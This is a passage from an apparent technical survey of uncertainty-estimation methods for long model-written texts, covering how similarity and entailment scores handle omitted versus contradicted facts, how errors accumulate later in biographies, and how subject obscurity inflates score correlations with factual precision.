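A simple model shows why this could get worse with length. Suppose each claim contributes two parts of equal size to a text's vector, one for the person the text is about and one for the claim itself. The part for the person is always the same, while the parts for different claims are at right angles to it and to one another. For two texts of n claims that have a share s of their claims in common,

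cosine similarity = (n + s) / (n + 1)

In a simple model that adds up the claims in a text, two texts about the same person with one claim each have a similarity of 0.5 if the claims differ and 1 if they match. With twenty claims each, the similarity is 0.95 even if the texts have no claim in common, because the parts of the embedding about the person all point in the same direction and add up, while the parts specific to each claim don't. Real embedding models don't simply add up claims, but they could compress factual differences in a similar way.

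When Zhang and colleagues applied short-answer methods to long text, they found unexpectedly high similarity between all pairs of responses. In their samples from Yi-34B-Chat, three biographies of the actor Chadwick Boseman agree on nearly everything except his year of birth. Of three biographies of Jonathan Haagensen, one describes him as a Danish actor born in Copenhagen, while the other two describe him as Brazilian but disagree about his date of birth. The short-answer methods assigned low uncertainty to both sets of biographies. LUQ, which checks each sentence separately, assigned higher uncertainty to Haagensen's.

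Two examples don't show how common the problem is. Similarities that all lie between 0.95 and 1 still rank subjects perfectly if they always rise with factual agreement. They fail when differences in style or length change the similarity more than differences in facts do, or when a fixed cut-off puts every text in one group.

Some scores based on whole texts do well despite this. Semantic isotropy, which also relies on embeddings, predicted precision well in Bhardwaj and colleagues' tests on 500-word biographies. The "lexical similarity" that did well in Zhang and colleagues' comparison also matched whole responses, using BERTScore rather than a count of shared words.

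If two texts must imply each other to be grouped together, any difference in what they claim separates them. A general measure of similarity can instead rate two texts as almost identical even when they give the same person different nationalities.

### Facts left out and facts contradicted

Suppose one biography says that its subject won a prize and another doesn't mention the prize. The two texts differ in meaning but don't contradict each other. The model's uncertainty about the prize may have been low both times, and the second biography may just have covered something else. The biographies would contradict each other if the second said that another person won the prize.

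Two-way implication treats both cases as different meanings. Suppose a model can state twenty optional facts about someone without error, and includes each one independently 70% of the time. Two samples both include or both omit a given fact with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. They match on all twenty in only about one in 54,000 pairs. Semantic entropy would be at its maximum even though the model has no uncertainty about any of the facts.

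Farquhar and colleagues noticed this problem when they considered regenerating each sentence of a biography from the text before it and computing semantic entropy over the new versions. One version might describe the person's family and another their profession. They concluded that this variation showed uncertainty about the order of the facts, not the facts themselves. They therefore turned each claim into questions and compared the answers, a method discussed in a later section.

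The wording of the request affects how much of this variation occurs. Zhang and colleagues' prompt told the models to begin with the person's birth and to include education, career milestones and awards, which leaves less room for samples to cover different things. *AGSC* (Luo, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) compared a detailed prompt of this kind with a plain request for a short biography. Uncertainty scores generally tracked factual precision better with the detailed prompt. Results from such prompts may therefore overstate how well uncertainty scores work for requests like "Tell me about Einstein".

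Entailment models have a label, "neutral", for facts that a text leaves out. A score has to turn that label into a degree of support. The table shows four of the ways to do this, for a claim that a sampled text confirms, leaves out or contradicts. The probabilities in brackets are invented and give, in order, the chances that the text implies the claim, is neutral toward it and contradicts it.

| Treatment of "neutral" | Confirmed (0.90, 0.08, 0.02) | Left out (0.02, 0.96, 0.02) | Contradicted (0.02, 0.08, 0.90) |
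|---|---|---|---|
| Counts as disagreement | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Counts as half | 0.94 | 0.50 | 0.06 |
| Dropped, with the rest rescaled | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| Counts as agreement | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.10 |

If a neutral label counts as disagreement, leaving out a prize is treated the same as denying it. If it counts as agreement, a text that never mentions the prize is treated as supporting the claim that the person won it, as strongly as a text that says so. A fabricated claim that no other sample mentions would then look well supported.

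LUQ drops the neutral probability because, according to Zhang and colleagues, neutral sentences generally don't affect the factuality of a response. The score can then depend on very small numbers. If the entailment and contradiction probabilities for the missing claim were 0.03 and 0.01 instead of 0.02 each, its support would rise from 0.50 to 0.75, although the model would still give a 96% probability that the text doesn't address the claim.

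This matters because 40% to 70% of the sentences that Luo and colleagues examined were labeled neutral. For each neutral sentence, their method, AGSC, compares the average probabilities of implication and contradiction. If these differ by more than 0.1, it splits the sentence into claims and checks each one. Otherwise it treats the sentence as irrelevant and skips it.

On GPT-4.1-mini's biographies, the full method, which treats neutral sentences specially, had an absolute correlation of 0.71 with factual precision. The correlation was 0.51 without the special treatment and 0.56 with neutral sentences counted at half weight. On LongFact, a set of prompts on 38 topics, the full method's correlation was 0.37, but the order of the two simpler versions was reversed, with 0.29 for no special treatment and 0.20 for half weight. No fixed value for neutral sentences seems to work best everywhere.

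Skipping sentences can also discard useful warnings. The earlier test on Llama 3 8B's biographies suggests that a claim no other sample mentions is more likely than average to be false. Luo and colleagues caution that in medical or legal text, a general entailment model may misclassify a contradiction as a neutral addition, and AGSC would then skip a false statement.

### Entailment models and long inputs

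Even a perfect entailment model would have trouble comparing whole biographies, because it gives each pair of texts only one label. If two biographies agree on nineteen claims and conflict on one, the correct label is "contradiction", the same as if they conflicted on all twenty.

In practice, the models used to judge whether one answer implies another are also less reliable on texts with many claims. Researchers commonly use versions of the DeBERTa model trained on MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs that people labelled by whether the first sentence implies the second. Kuhn and colleagues checked the grouping by hand only on short answers.

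Even a small change in format can affect an entailment model's output. The system in *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* put each answer into a "Question: … Answer: …" template before comparing it with others. This systematically lowered the model's probability that one answer implied another, even when the two were nearly identical, because the model had not seen such inputs in training.

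Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of length indirectly. LUQ compares a sentence from one response with the whole of another sampled response. A variant, LUQ-Pair, compares it with each sentence of that other response and keeps the highest support score, so both inputs are short. This strengthened the correlation between the uncertainty score and factual precision for all six models, but only by 0.009 to 0.029.

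Later results are mixed. In Luo and colleagues' experiments, LUQ-Pair had a stronger Pearson correlation than LUQ in all three tests on LongFact but in only one of three on biographies. For GPT-4.1-mini's biographies, the correlation fell from 0.55 with LUQ to 0.38 with LUQ-Pair. This may be because taking the highest of many values gives the entailment model more chances to detect support where there is none.

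A better entailment model also helps. Luo and colleagues divide long responses into overlapping chunks that fit within the model's input limit and, for each sentence, use the chunk that most supports it. On biographies, the correlation was 0.63 with a small DeBERTa model, 0.71 with the large one and 0.74 with GPT-5 as the judge.

These experiments measure the final uncertainty score and don't check whether the individual labels are right. They suggest that long inputs cause some of the loss, but probably not most of it, because shortening them brings only modest gains.

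Training a model specifically to compare answers can help much more on short questions. Hoche and colleagues trained one on answers sampled from Llama 3.1 8B and used it for the grouping step. The average AUROC of semantic entropy rose from 0.61 to 0.73 over 18 combinations of model and dataset, some of which included questions about images.

A training method that groups answers by meaning assumes that all correct answers to a question mean the same thing. This is reasonable when the question is "What is the capital of France?", but two completely accurate biographies of the same person can share few claims. Using this method on biographies would teach the model to treat texts with different content as equivalent.

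### Grouping smaller units

Some recent methods still use clustering but apply it to parts of a text. AGSC groups sentences and claims by topic, such as a scientist's research or personal life, rather than by shared meaning. It embeds the sentences and claims from all the samples and gives each one a degree of membership in every topic. It then averages the uncertainty within each topic and gives more weight to topics that take up more of the response.

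AGSC's correlation with factual precision on biographies was 0.71 for GPT-4.1-mini, 0.65 for Qwen 2.5 32B and 0.34 for Llama 3 70B. Semantic entropy, which needs token probabilities, had correlations of 0.25 for Qwen and 0.24 for Llama. AGSC also took about 60% less time than splitting every sentence into claims.

It is doubtful that the topics themselves contribute to these results. Let U(h) be the uncertainty of unit h, γₕₖ its membership in topic k, N the number of units in the response and Mₖ the sum of all memberships in topic k. The published formulas give

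Σₖ (Mₖ/N) × (1/Mₖ) Σₕ γₕₖ U(h) = (1/N) Σₕ U(h)

because each unit's memberships add up to 1. The topic weights cancel and leave the plain average of the units' uncertainties. Luo and colleagues nevertheless report that removing the clusters lowered the correlation from 0.71 to 0.68 on biographies and from 0.37 to 0.20 on LongFact. The formulas can't produce that difference, so it must come from something else in the implementation or from chance. The changes to the units and to the treatment of neutral sentences are better supported explanations for AGSC's performance.

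*SeSE* (Zhao, Peng and colleagues, 2025) scores each claim separately. It extracts the claims from one response and builds a graph that links each claim to every sampled response that implies it, so two responses can support the same claim even if they match on nothing else. It then groups the claims and responses into the nested clusters that describe the graph most compactly. A claim gets low uncertainty if it lies in a densely connected part of the graph and high uncertainty if it has few links.

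The SeSE paper tested its method on 7,407 claims that DeepSeek-V3.1 and Gemini 3 Flash wrote about people and other subjects with Wikipedia pages. SeSE's AUROC was between 0.81 and 0.86, compared with 0.78 to 0.85 for a version of semantic entropy adapted to score claims. The nested clusters added between 0.01 and 0.06, so most of the performance came from scoring claims instead of whole responses.

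SeSE doesn't separate omission from contradiction in long text. Its short-answer version counts a neutral relation between two answers as half an implication, but in its graph of claims a link is either present or absent. If most samples leave out a true claim about a prize, that claim has few links, and so does a false claim that most samples contradict.

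## Errors later in a text and the confidence attached to them

Claims later in a biography are false more often than those near the start. The model computes the probabilities of these later claims from everything it has already written, including its own mistakes. A claim-level score can therefore mislead if confidence does not fall along with accuracy.

### How accuracy changes over a text

In 2023, Min and colleagues found that InstructGPT, ChatGPT and PerplexityAI all had clearly lower factual precision in the later parts of the biographies they generated. The researchers thought this was probably because basic facts such as nationality and profession come first and appear more often in training data, and because an early error can lead to further ones.

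Their labels offer some support for the second cause. Annotators marked about 14% of the claims in InstructGPT's biographies and 10% of those in ChatGPT's as irrelevant. Nearly all of these irrelevant claims depended on an earlier unsupported claim. Because irrelevant claims count against the score, one early error could lower the measured precision of the text that followed.

Zhao and colleagues, who developed the BAFE grader, asked a newer model, GPT-4o, for biographies of the same 183 people in about 100, 200, 300, 400 or 500 words. Factual precision fell from 94.5% at 100 words to 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at 500. For 140 other subjects, such as the Hendra virus, it fell from 98.1% at 100 words to 96.9% at 500.

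The seemingly small drop for biographies means that the share of false claims rises from 5.5% to 9.5%. If the number of claims grows in proportion to length, a 500-word biography contains between eight and nine times as many false claims as a 100-word one.

The figures also suggest that precision falls soon after the opening and changes little afterwards, at least for GPT-4o. If each longer biography were a shorter one with text added, the second hundred words would have a precision of 89.9%, and the next three hundred would average 89.4%. When GPT-4o chose its own length, its first sentences had a precision of 97.1%, its second sentences 92.0%, and everything after the first sentence 90.8%.

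Accuracy also declines in other formats. In SLAQ, a benchmark described in a later section, it falls from 51% to 30% across five facts requested in one prompt. Errors in summaries tend to come near the end.

### Three explanations for biographies

Zhao and colleagues tested three possible causes of the decline: early errors lead to later ones, accuracy is harder to maintain after a long text, or the model runs out of facts it can reliably reproduce.

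One study looked for spreading errors by marking each claim 1 if it was false and 0 if it was true, then measuring the correlation between the marks of nearby claims. For neighbouring claims the correlation was about 0.1 for GPT-4o and GPT-3.5, and 0.18 for Llama 3.1 8B. For claims further apart it was close to zero.

A correlation of 0.1 between neighbouring claims can still matter for the next claim. If 10% of claims are false, a claim has a 19% chance of being false when the previous one is false, compared with 9% when the previous one is true. After a false claim, the risk roughly doubles for the next claim and then quickly returns to normal. Some of this increase may not come from one error causing another, because neighbouring claims often come from the same sentence and concern the same doubtful event.

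This measure compares each claim with the average for its own biography, so it can detect only variation within a text. If every claim in a biography is false, there is no variation and the correlation is undefined. The measure would therefore miss the most extreme case of a spreading error.

Zhao and colleagues also tested causation directly by having GPT-4o introduce a factual error into the first sentence of a biography. For example, it changed Harrison Ford's date of birth from July 13, 1942 to July 14, 1943. GPT-4o then continued from either the original or the altered sentence.

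| Part of the biography | Precision, original opening | Precision, altered opening |
|---|---|---|
| First sentence | 97.1% | 83.0% |
| Second sentence | 92.0% | 91.5% |
| Everything after the first sentence | 90.8% | 91.2% |

The error in the opening sentence barely affected the second sentence and did no measurable harm to the text as a whole. In one example, the altered opening moved the radio broadcaster Mike Trivisonno from Cleveland to Cincinnati. The next sentence still placed his show in Cleveland, and the biography ended by calling him one of Cleveland's most iconic radio personalities. It also left out his date of birth, which the original version had given incorrectly. Precision rose slightly, possibly because of omissions like this.

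This is good evidence that GPT-4o can recover from a wrong detail when it has learned the right one. It is weaker evidence about errors that a model makes by itself. GPT-4o had evidently learned that Trivisonno worked in Cleveland, whereas a model that gets someone's profession wrong may not have learned the right answer. Also, in both published examples, little else in the biography depended on the altered detail.

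In a test of the effect of length, GPT-4o wrote a section of varying length on a person's early life or personal life, followed by 200 words on their career. The precision of the career section changed little. It fell from 92.5% to 92.3% as the early-life section grew from 100 to about 400 words, and rose from 92.5% to 92.8% as the personal-life section grew from about 150 to 450 words.

This result is also evidence against early errors causing later ones, and here the errors were the model's own. A longer section on early life normally contains more false claims, but they did not make the career section less accurate. Ordinary mistakes in GPT-4o's biographies seem to have little effect on the accuracy of later sections, at least when those sections cover a different topic.

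The remaining explanation is that the model starts with the facts it is most likely to get right. Zhao and colleagues compared 400 words on one topic with 200 words on each of two topics, with each topic equally represented in both versions. Splitting the words raised precision by 2.3 to 2.9 percentage points, including a rise from 82.5% to 85.4% for early life and personal life. If the first half of a 400-word text is as accurate as a 200-word section, the second half has a precision of only 79.6%.

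Changing the topic could also stop an error from affecting related claims, so this experiment doesn't completely separate the first explanation from the third. But the near-zero correlation between distant claims makes running out of facts the more likely cause.

One of the examples fits that explanation poorly. GPT-4o's 200-word biography of the Indian judge Nisar Ahmad Kakru wrongly states that he became Chief Justice of the Andhra Pradesh High Court in 2009. Zhao and colleagues present this as the kind of speculative detail that longer texts add, but the 100-word version had already dated the appointment to February 2010. GPT-4o gave two different dates for the same event, rather than running out of facts to include.

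### Tasks in which early errors spread

The SALT experiments by Amit and colleagues suggest the opposite. Across their tasks, models were less accurate later in an answer, and accuracy fell to about 50% once 15% of the preceding items were wrong. This alone doesn't show that early errors cause later ones, because a difficult problem can produce both.

Amit and colleagues therefore changed earlier letters of the model's answers in the DNA task, either corrupting correct letters or correcting wrong ones, and had the model write the next letter again. The correct letter at any position is the complement of the input letter there, so these changes don't affect what should come next. The researchers compared each result with what the same model wrote at the same position after its original prefix.

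Corrupting the prefix made the next letter less likely to be correct. The share of correct letters in the whole prefix had about twice the effect of the share in the last ten letters. With each adjusted for the other, raising the share from 0 to 1 increased the probability of a correct next letter by 0.37 for the whole prefix and by 0.19 for the last ten letters. Corrupting the whole prefix lowered that probability by 0.23 on average, while correcting the prefix raised it by only 0.12.

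Accuracy fell as answers got longer, even when the prefix was equally correct, but the fall levelled off, with about 95% of it occurring by the 67th letter. Amit and colleagues call this length effect a bounded background burden and think later errors depend mainly on whether the prefix is correct.

The length effect is bounded, but the average fall was 0.43, larger than the 0.37 effect of the whole prefix. With a fully correct prefix, the estimated probability fell from 0.92 at the start of an answer to 0.23 in the longest answers, slightly below the 0.25 expected from guessing among four letters. Amit and colleagues did not vary length experimentally, so they treat this result as an association.

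The biography and DNA results differ by more than the size of the intervention can explain. The altered openings lowered the precision of the first sentence by 14 percentage points. If biographies responded as DNA answers do, with an effect of 0.42 before adjustment for the last ten letters, the second sentence would lose about 6 points, but it lost only 0.5. The comparison is less informative for the rest of the biography, because a single false claim soon becomes a tiny share of the prefix. With five to seven claims in the first sentence, the DNA effect implies an average loss of only one or two points across those later sentences.

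Differences between the tasks probably explain much of the gap. In the DNA task, a model has to keep its place in a long, repetitive input. The letters it has already written may help it do so, and corrupting them could make it lose its place. When writing a biography, a model recalls separate facts from memory, and a wrong date of birth gives little guidance on where the person went to university.

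Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) suggest another mechanism in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They gave models a list of words, each with a number attached. At every turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The researchers replaced the model's earlier totals with ones that contained a chosen share of errors. They counted an addition as correct if it followed correctly from the previous total, even when that total was wrong.

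Accuracy at turn 100 fell as the share of errors in the history rose. Very large models that answered without a reasoning stage, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi-K2, were almost perfect after a fully correct history, so length alone hardly reduced their accuracy. Their accuracy still fell when the history contained errors. Sinha and colleagues relate this to in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its input. A history of wrong sums could serve as examples of wrong answers. This mechanism should be weaker in a biography, where successive sentences do not repeat the same operation.

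The effect of earlier errors also depends on the model. Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer kept the same accuracy at turn 100 even when every earlier total was wrong. In SALT, however, reasoning models were as likely as other models to continue badly after many errors. That comparison used unaltered prefixes, and the models reasoned only before writing the whole answer, not between items. Zhao and colleagues tested altered openings only on GPT-4o, which has no such reasoning stage, so their test does not show how reasoning models handle early errors in biographies.

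### Errors that require further errors

An early error is most likely to spread when later statements have to agree with it. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) designed questions with this property for *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*. They asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 whether a number was prime, whether any US senator had both represented a given state and attended a given college, and whether a series of flights connected two cities. There were 500 questions of each type.

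The models nearly always began with "Yes" or "No" and then explained their answer. For example, GPT-4 wrongly answered that 9677 is not prime and justified this with the factorization 13 × 745. When asked separately, it correctly said that 13 is not a factor of 9677.

ChatGPT identified 67% of the false claims in its own explanations when shown them in a separate conversation, and GPT-4 identified 87%. Zhang and colleagues call these errors snowballed hallucinations. The model had enough information to reject the false claim but generated it to support an answer it had already given.

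Asking the models to think step by step reduced wrong answers to zero on the senator questions, to at most 10% on primes and to at most 30% on flights. When GPT-4 still answered wrongly, about 95% of its responses contained snowballed errors. A mistake in an early reasoning step could lead to later errors, just as a wrong "Yes" or "No" could.

These questions are close to a worst case, because no true factorization can support the claim that a prime number is not prime. Zhang and colleagues expected snowballing in open-ended text too but did not test it there. A model that gives a false city in the first sentence of a biography can still write true sentences afterwards, as GPT-4o did for Trivisonno. This is much harder after a false profession, because the career, employers and awards all have to fit it.

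### What probabilities measure after an error

A token's probability depends on the text before it, so it measures how well the token continues that text. This can differ from how likely the resulting statement is to be true.

Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.6 to a person being an architect. Once it has written "architect", it gives a probability of 0.9 to his having founded an architectural practice. He could have done so only if he was an architect, so the model's overall probability for the claim is

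P(practice) = P(architect) × P(practice | architect) = 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54

The score computed from the tokens of the second claim is 0.9. The doubt about his profession affected the probability of one earlier word, but not the probabilities of any later tokens. Ten more claims about his buildings and prizes could each score just as high, even though they all depend on that word.

Snel and Oh (2025), in *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones*, found this pattern within short stretches of false text. They used RAGTruth, a collection of model outputs in which annotators marked the hallucinated words. For three Llama 2 models and Mistral 7B, they calculated how well scores such as entropy distinguished hallucinated tokens from the rest. The AUROC was close to 0.8 for the first token of a hallucinated stretch, but only slightly above 0.5 for later ones. Because the typical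 stretch was six to eight tokens long, the scores barely distinguished most hallucinated tokens from the rest.

The first token's advantage may arise partly because hallucinated stretches often begin with a name, number or other content word, while the comparison group includes many easily predicted words such as "of" and "the". Snel and Oh checked that true text shows no similar pattern by position in the response, but a stricter test would compare the first tokens of false names with those of true names. Detection also varied greatly from one response to another.

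Even the first token may give little warning in larger models. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) examined short answers in which a model confidently chose a wrong first token although it had given the correct answer a probability of at least 0.2. These cases made up a larger share of errors as models grew, and larger models were more decisive both when right and when wrong. The experiments covered only the first token of a short answer. A long text has several points where the model commits to a fact, such as a person's profession and then their employer, and these may not all behave alike.

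There is only weak evidence on long text that the highest token entropy within a claim is a better score than an average over its tokens, as it should be if a single token signals the error. In *IUQ*, Fan, Duan and Xu (2026) tested both kinds of score on claims by five open models. Maximum token entropy had an average AUROC of 0.64 on biographies, compared with 0.62 for perplexity, which averages over tokens. On LongFact, maximum token entropy scored 0.54 and perplexity 0.55. Taking the maximum within a claim cannot help when the only uncertain token came several sentences earlier.

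Removing the prefix helped more. Fan and colleagues turned each claim into short questions, asked them without the biography, and averaged the entropy of the answers. For the same five models, the AUROC was 0.72 on biographies and 0.60 on LongFact, though Llama 3.3 did slightly worse on biographies with this method than with perplexity. Removing the prefix was not the only change, since the questions also have short answers and the score averages over several of them.

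### A fabricated career that other samples repeat

Comparing sampled responses avoids relying on token probabilities, but samples can share a false starting point. Fan and colleagues give the example of Rory Byrne, an engineer and racing-car designer. Llama 3.3 70B wrote a consistent biography of him as an Irish architect, with an invented firm, building and prizes, and all 11 of its claims were false.

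The table shows five of them. The second column gives how many of the five samples, including the biography itself, support the claim. Faithfulness measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how well the model's answers to separate questions fit the claim and the claims before it.

| Claim about Rory Byrne | Supporting samples | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| He is an Irish architect | 3 | 0.17 |
| He influenced architectural practices globally | 3 | 0.30 |
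| He was born in Dublin in 1950 | 2 | 0.58 |
| He founded Baxter Byrne Associates | 1 | 0.30 |
| He won the President's Award of Excellence in Architecture | 1 | 0.72 |

Three of the five samples called him an architect, so agreement partly supported the error that the rest of the biography depended on. Agreement worked better on the specific invented details. No other sample supported six of the 11 claims, including those about the firm and the prizes. Average support across the 11 was only 0.35, which would be a clear warning about the biography as a whole. Agreement mainly failed on the profession and on vague praise that could apply to almost any successful architect.

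When Fan and colleagues asked for Byrne's profession separately, the model answered "architect" once and "civil engineer" twice. The inconsistency revealed its uncertainty, though none was "car designer". When they asked what award he had received, all three answers named architecture prizes, even though the question didn't mention architecture. The biography's opening therefore wasn't the only source of the false profession.

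IUQ combines support from other samples with a penalty for claims that conflict with the model's separate answers. The penalty also carries over to later claims. For claim number i, it is

W(cᵢ) = Σⱼ (1 − F(cⱼ)) × exp(−λ(i − j)), summed over j from 1 to i

where F is faithfulness and λ determines how quickly an earlier conflict loses its influence. The published formula then multiplies W by the support from other samples, which would make a claim more uncertain the more samples support it. The description of the Byrne example implies the opposite, so the implementation probably combines them differently.

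The method averaged an AUROC of 0.864 on biographies by six models, compared with 0.833 for support from other samples alone. Most of the gain seems to come from the separate questions. In a test on four of the models, carrying the penalty forward raised the AUROC only from 0.849 to 0.856 on biographies and from 0.733 to 0.738 on LongFact. Letting penalties accumulate over the whole text lowered the AUROC on biographies to 0.812. This fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that an error in a biography usually affects only the claims right after it.

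Fan and colleagues offer another test as evidence that models invent facts to fit what they have already written. They compared the separate answers either with the claims up to and including the one being scored, or with only the claims after it. Using the later claims gave a lower AUROC for all six models on biographies and for five of six on LongFact. But this version also left out the claim being scored, so some of the difference could come from no longer checking whether the model's answers contradict that claim.

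### Whether confidence falls where errors rise

The most direct measurement comes from SALT, in which Amit and colleagues calculated the expected calibration error at each relative position in an answer, using the mean token probability as the confidence. This error rose steadily from about 0.2 near the beginning to above 0.5 near the end. Accuracy fell over the same stretch, so confidence probably fell too little or not at all. For example, a constant confidence of 0.85 would produce such a rise if accuracy fell from 0.65 to 0.30.

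Grouping similar scores and replacing each with its group's accuracy on separate data reversed the trend. Calibration error was then high at the start of an answer but soon dropped and stayed much lower. This is probably because the same raw score corresponds to higher accuracy early in an answer than later. Later items outnumber early ones, so a group that pools them has an average accuracy that is too low for the early items. If this explanation is right, a calibration method would need to account for position as well as score.

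However, confidence that is too high throughout the second half of an answer could rank its items correctly. Also, SALT's answers are matrices, letters and lists, where errors spread more easily than in GPT-4o's biographies.

For biographies, Min and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues measured accuracy at different positions in the text, but not uncertainty scores. Perplexity tends to fall in longer outputs, which suggests that average confidence rises when it should fall. However, that evidence comes from translations, summaries and arithmetic, and from comparing different outputs rather than positions within one output.

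How easily uncertainty methods detect a late error should depend on its cause. When a model runs out of well-known facts, it has to guess at details, and guesses tend to vary between samples. Agreement should then fall along with accuracy, as it did for Byrne's firm and prizes. When a later claim follows from an earlier error, it can be probable given the preceding text and common across samples, which makes it harder to detect. If Zhao and colleagues are right that running out of facts is the main cause in biographies, most late errors there should be easier to detect. Vague filler is an exception, since a model short of facts may write the same empty praise in every sample.

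## Little-known subjects and rare facts

A model can also lack facts from the first sentence of its answer if the subject rarely appears in its training data (a "long-tail entity"). Model-written biographies of little-known people contain many more false claims than those of famous people, and their uncertainty scores are usually higher. This difference makes the scores look good on a test set that includes both groups, but it doesn't help them rank biographies of people who are equally well known.

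### Measuring how well known a subject is

Developers seldom publish the text that a model learned from, so researchers estimate indirectly how often a subject appears in it. For each person in the FActScore set, Min and colleagues used either the number of times the person appears in Wikipedia or the number of views the person's page received, whichever was larger. Either number alone can be too low, for example when software fails to match a mention to the right person. They divided people into five bands, from "very rare" (a value below 100) to "very frequent" (100,000 or more), and sampled evenly from all five.

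In *The Chronicles of RiDiC*, Braslavski, Iarosh and colleagues (2026) sorted rivers, natural disasters and car models by their English Wikipedia page views in 2024, then split each class into three tiers with equal total views. The top tier for rivers, which includes the Rio Grande, has only 81 of the roughly 40,900 rivers.

How well known a subject appears to be depends on the measure. Views of English and Chinese pages had a correlation of 0.62 for rivers but only 0.16 for disasters. Views also rise when a subject is in the news, so the Spanish floods of 2024 are in the middle tier, although a model trained on older text would know nothing about them.

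Little-known subjects are also more likely to share a name with other subjects. English Wikipedia, for instance, lists eight Colorado Rivers. If a prompt gives only the name, sampled responses may describe different rivers and disagree even though each is accurate.

### Accuracy and uncertainty by frequency

In 2023, Min and colleagues found that the factual precision of ChatGPT's biographies fell from 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the least known. PerplexityAI lost half of its precision over the same range, even though it could search the web. Earlier studies had found that retrieval made accuracy on short questions robust to rarity, but it did not do so for biographies.

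Gaps in Wikipedia explain only part of ChatGPT's drop in precision. Min and colleagues searched the wider web for 30 of its unsupported claims about people classed as rare or very rare, and found that 3 were true. If 10% of the unsupported claims about the least-known people were true, precision for that band would rise from 16% to about 24%. The sample is small, but even if 27% were true, roughly the top of the 95% confidence interval, precision would still be below 40%.

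In 2024, Zhang and colleagues sorted their LUQ results by the same five bands. Factual precision generally rose with frequency and uncertainty scores fell, as useful scores should when precision rises.

Newer models still make errors on sets made up mostly of little-known subjects. Braslavski and colleagues found that even frontier models hallucinated about the rivers, disasters and cars in their set, more than three quarters of which are in the bottom tier. Their test probably misses the hardest cases, because it leaves out subjects whose Wikipedia pages were too short to check claims against. *Dreaming Up Authors* (2026) reports an effect of rarity when models are asked who wrote an academic paper. Models hallucinated less often about papers with more citations, across all the models and disciplines tested.

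A model can guess without showing uncertainty. Min and colleagues tested an automatic method that checks a claim against other samples from the same model and takes a majority vote. It accepted the false claim that Samuel Oboh, a Canadian architect, is Nigerian. They attribute the mistake to a strong association between names and nationalities. A model that guesses from a name may make the same guess in every sample.

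The majority vote did poorly overall at finding ChatGPT's unsupported claims. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 48. The best method that used the same judge and looked up Wikipedia passages scored 70.5, and calling every claim unsupported would have scored 58. An earlier study had found that checking agreement between samples worked nearly as well as looking claims up, but Min and colleagues suggest that the subjects in that study were better known.

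### An obscure subject and an obscure detail

A famous person's biography can also contain rare facts, such as the year of a minor award. Page views measure the person's popularity, so they can't identify these facts.

Suppose a claim-level score gives 0.9 to facts the model has learned well and 0.4 to guesses, and a response-level score is the average over 24 claims. A biography of an obscure person with 18 guesses gets 0.53. A biography of a famous person with two guesses gets 0.86, compared with 0.90 with no guesses. If the average also varies by 0.05 for unrelated reasons, such as style, the 18 guesses are still easy to detect, but the two guesses are hard to distinguish from that variation.

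The claim-level score avoids this problem because it scores a guess at 0.4 in either biography. Obscure details therefore cause problems mainly for response-level scores. If Zhao and colleagues are right that models run out of well-known facts, obscure details are also common in long biographies of well-known people.

### What a score gains from differences in fame

Because the FActScore set covers all five bands evenly, a score can do well on it just by separating famous people from obscure ones. If ChatGPT's precision fell in equal steps from 80% to 16% across the bands, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points within each band, a score that gave every person their band's average precision would have a correlation of 0.83 with precision. With a standard deviation of 25 points, the correlation would still be 0.67.

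For comparison, LUQ's best correlation on any model was 0.85. The imaginary score can't rank two people in the same band, and anyone could compute it from page views without sampling any responses. It has the same weakness as a high macro-AUROC that comes from differences between texts.

LUQ's results for different models give some idea of how much real scores depend on such differences.

| Model | Average factual precision | Correlation of LUQ with precision (absolute) |
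|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 80.8% | 0.60 |
| GPT-3.5 | 68.3% | 0.71 |
| Yi-34B-Chat | 55.7% | 0.74 |
| Tulu-2-70B | 47.2% | 0.78 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 43.2% | 0.85 |
| Vicuna-33B | 42.5% | 0.72 |

Apart from Vicuna, more accurate models show weaker correlations. The narrower range of precision mentioned earlier could cause this. If LUQ's score is equally noisy for GPT-4 and Gemini, GPT-4's precision would need to vary slightly less than half as much as Gemini's to produce the two correlations.

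Zhang and colleagues attribute GPT-4's result to its refusals. The model answered every prompt about people in the top three bands but refused roughly 25% of prompts about rare people and 30% of prompts about very rare people. They conclude that LUQ suits models that are less accurate and less able to express their uncertainty. Their account is compatible with the narrow-range explanation, because the refusals probably removed many of the biographies that would have been easiest to flag.

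GPT-4's precision and uncertainty were also fairly constant across the bands, so fame could contribute little to its correlation of 0.60. LUQ apparently does more than separate famous people from obscure ones. Zhang and colleagues do not offer the narrow-range explanation or draw this conclusion. Calculating the correlation separately within each band would be a direct test.

### Subjects with long Wikipedia articles

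Bouchard and colleagues collected texts about elements, scientific laws, nerves and mountains, which provide another test. For each category they chose the 100 subjects with the longest Wikipedia articles, so all are well documented. The table compares these texts with biographies, using the highest correlation any score achieved for each model.

| Model | Best correlation, biographies | Best correlation, science and geography | Correct claims, biographies | Correct claims, science and geography |
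|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0.74 | 0.54 | 72.3% | 70.7% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 0.71 | 0.39 | 73.3% | 68.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.70 | 0.62 | 64.7% | 68.0% |
| GPT-4o | 0.60 | 0.37 | 79.2% | 74.1% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.70 | 0.48 | 68.6% | 73.4% |

The best correlation fell for every model, although average accuracy was about the same on both sets. A narrower range of precision is again a plausible cause, since precision can vary less from text to text even when the average stays the same. If the subjects are all well documented, more of the errors may be obscure details spread fairly evenly across the texts.

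This is an inference, and it can't explain everything. A narrower range alone should weaken every score, but for GPT-4o-mini, the correlation for non-contradiction between whole responses rose from 0.18 to 0.62. For Llama 4, the correlation for claim-response entailment fell from 0.70 to 0.09. Under the same noise model, precision would have to vary about 90% less to cause a fall that large.

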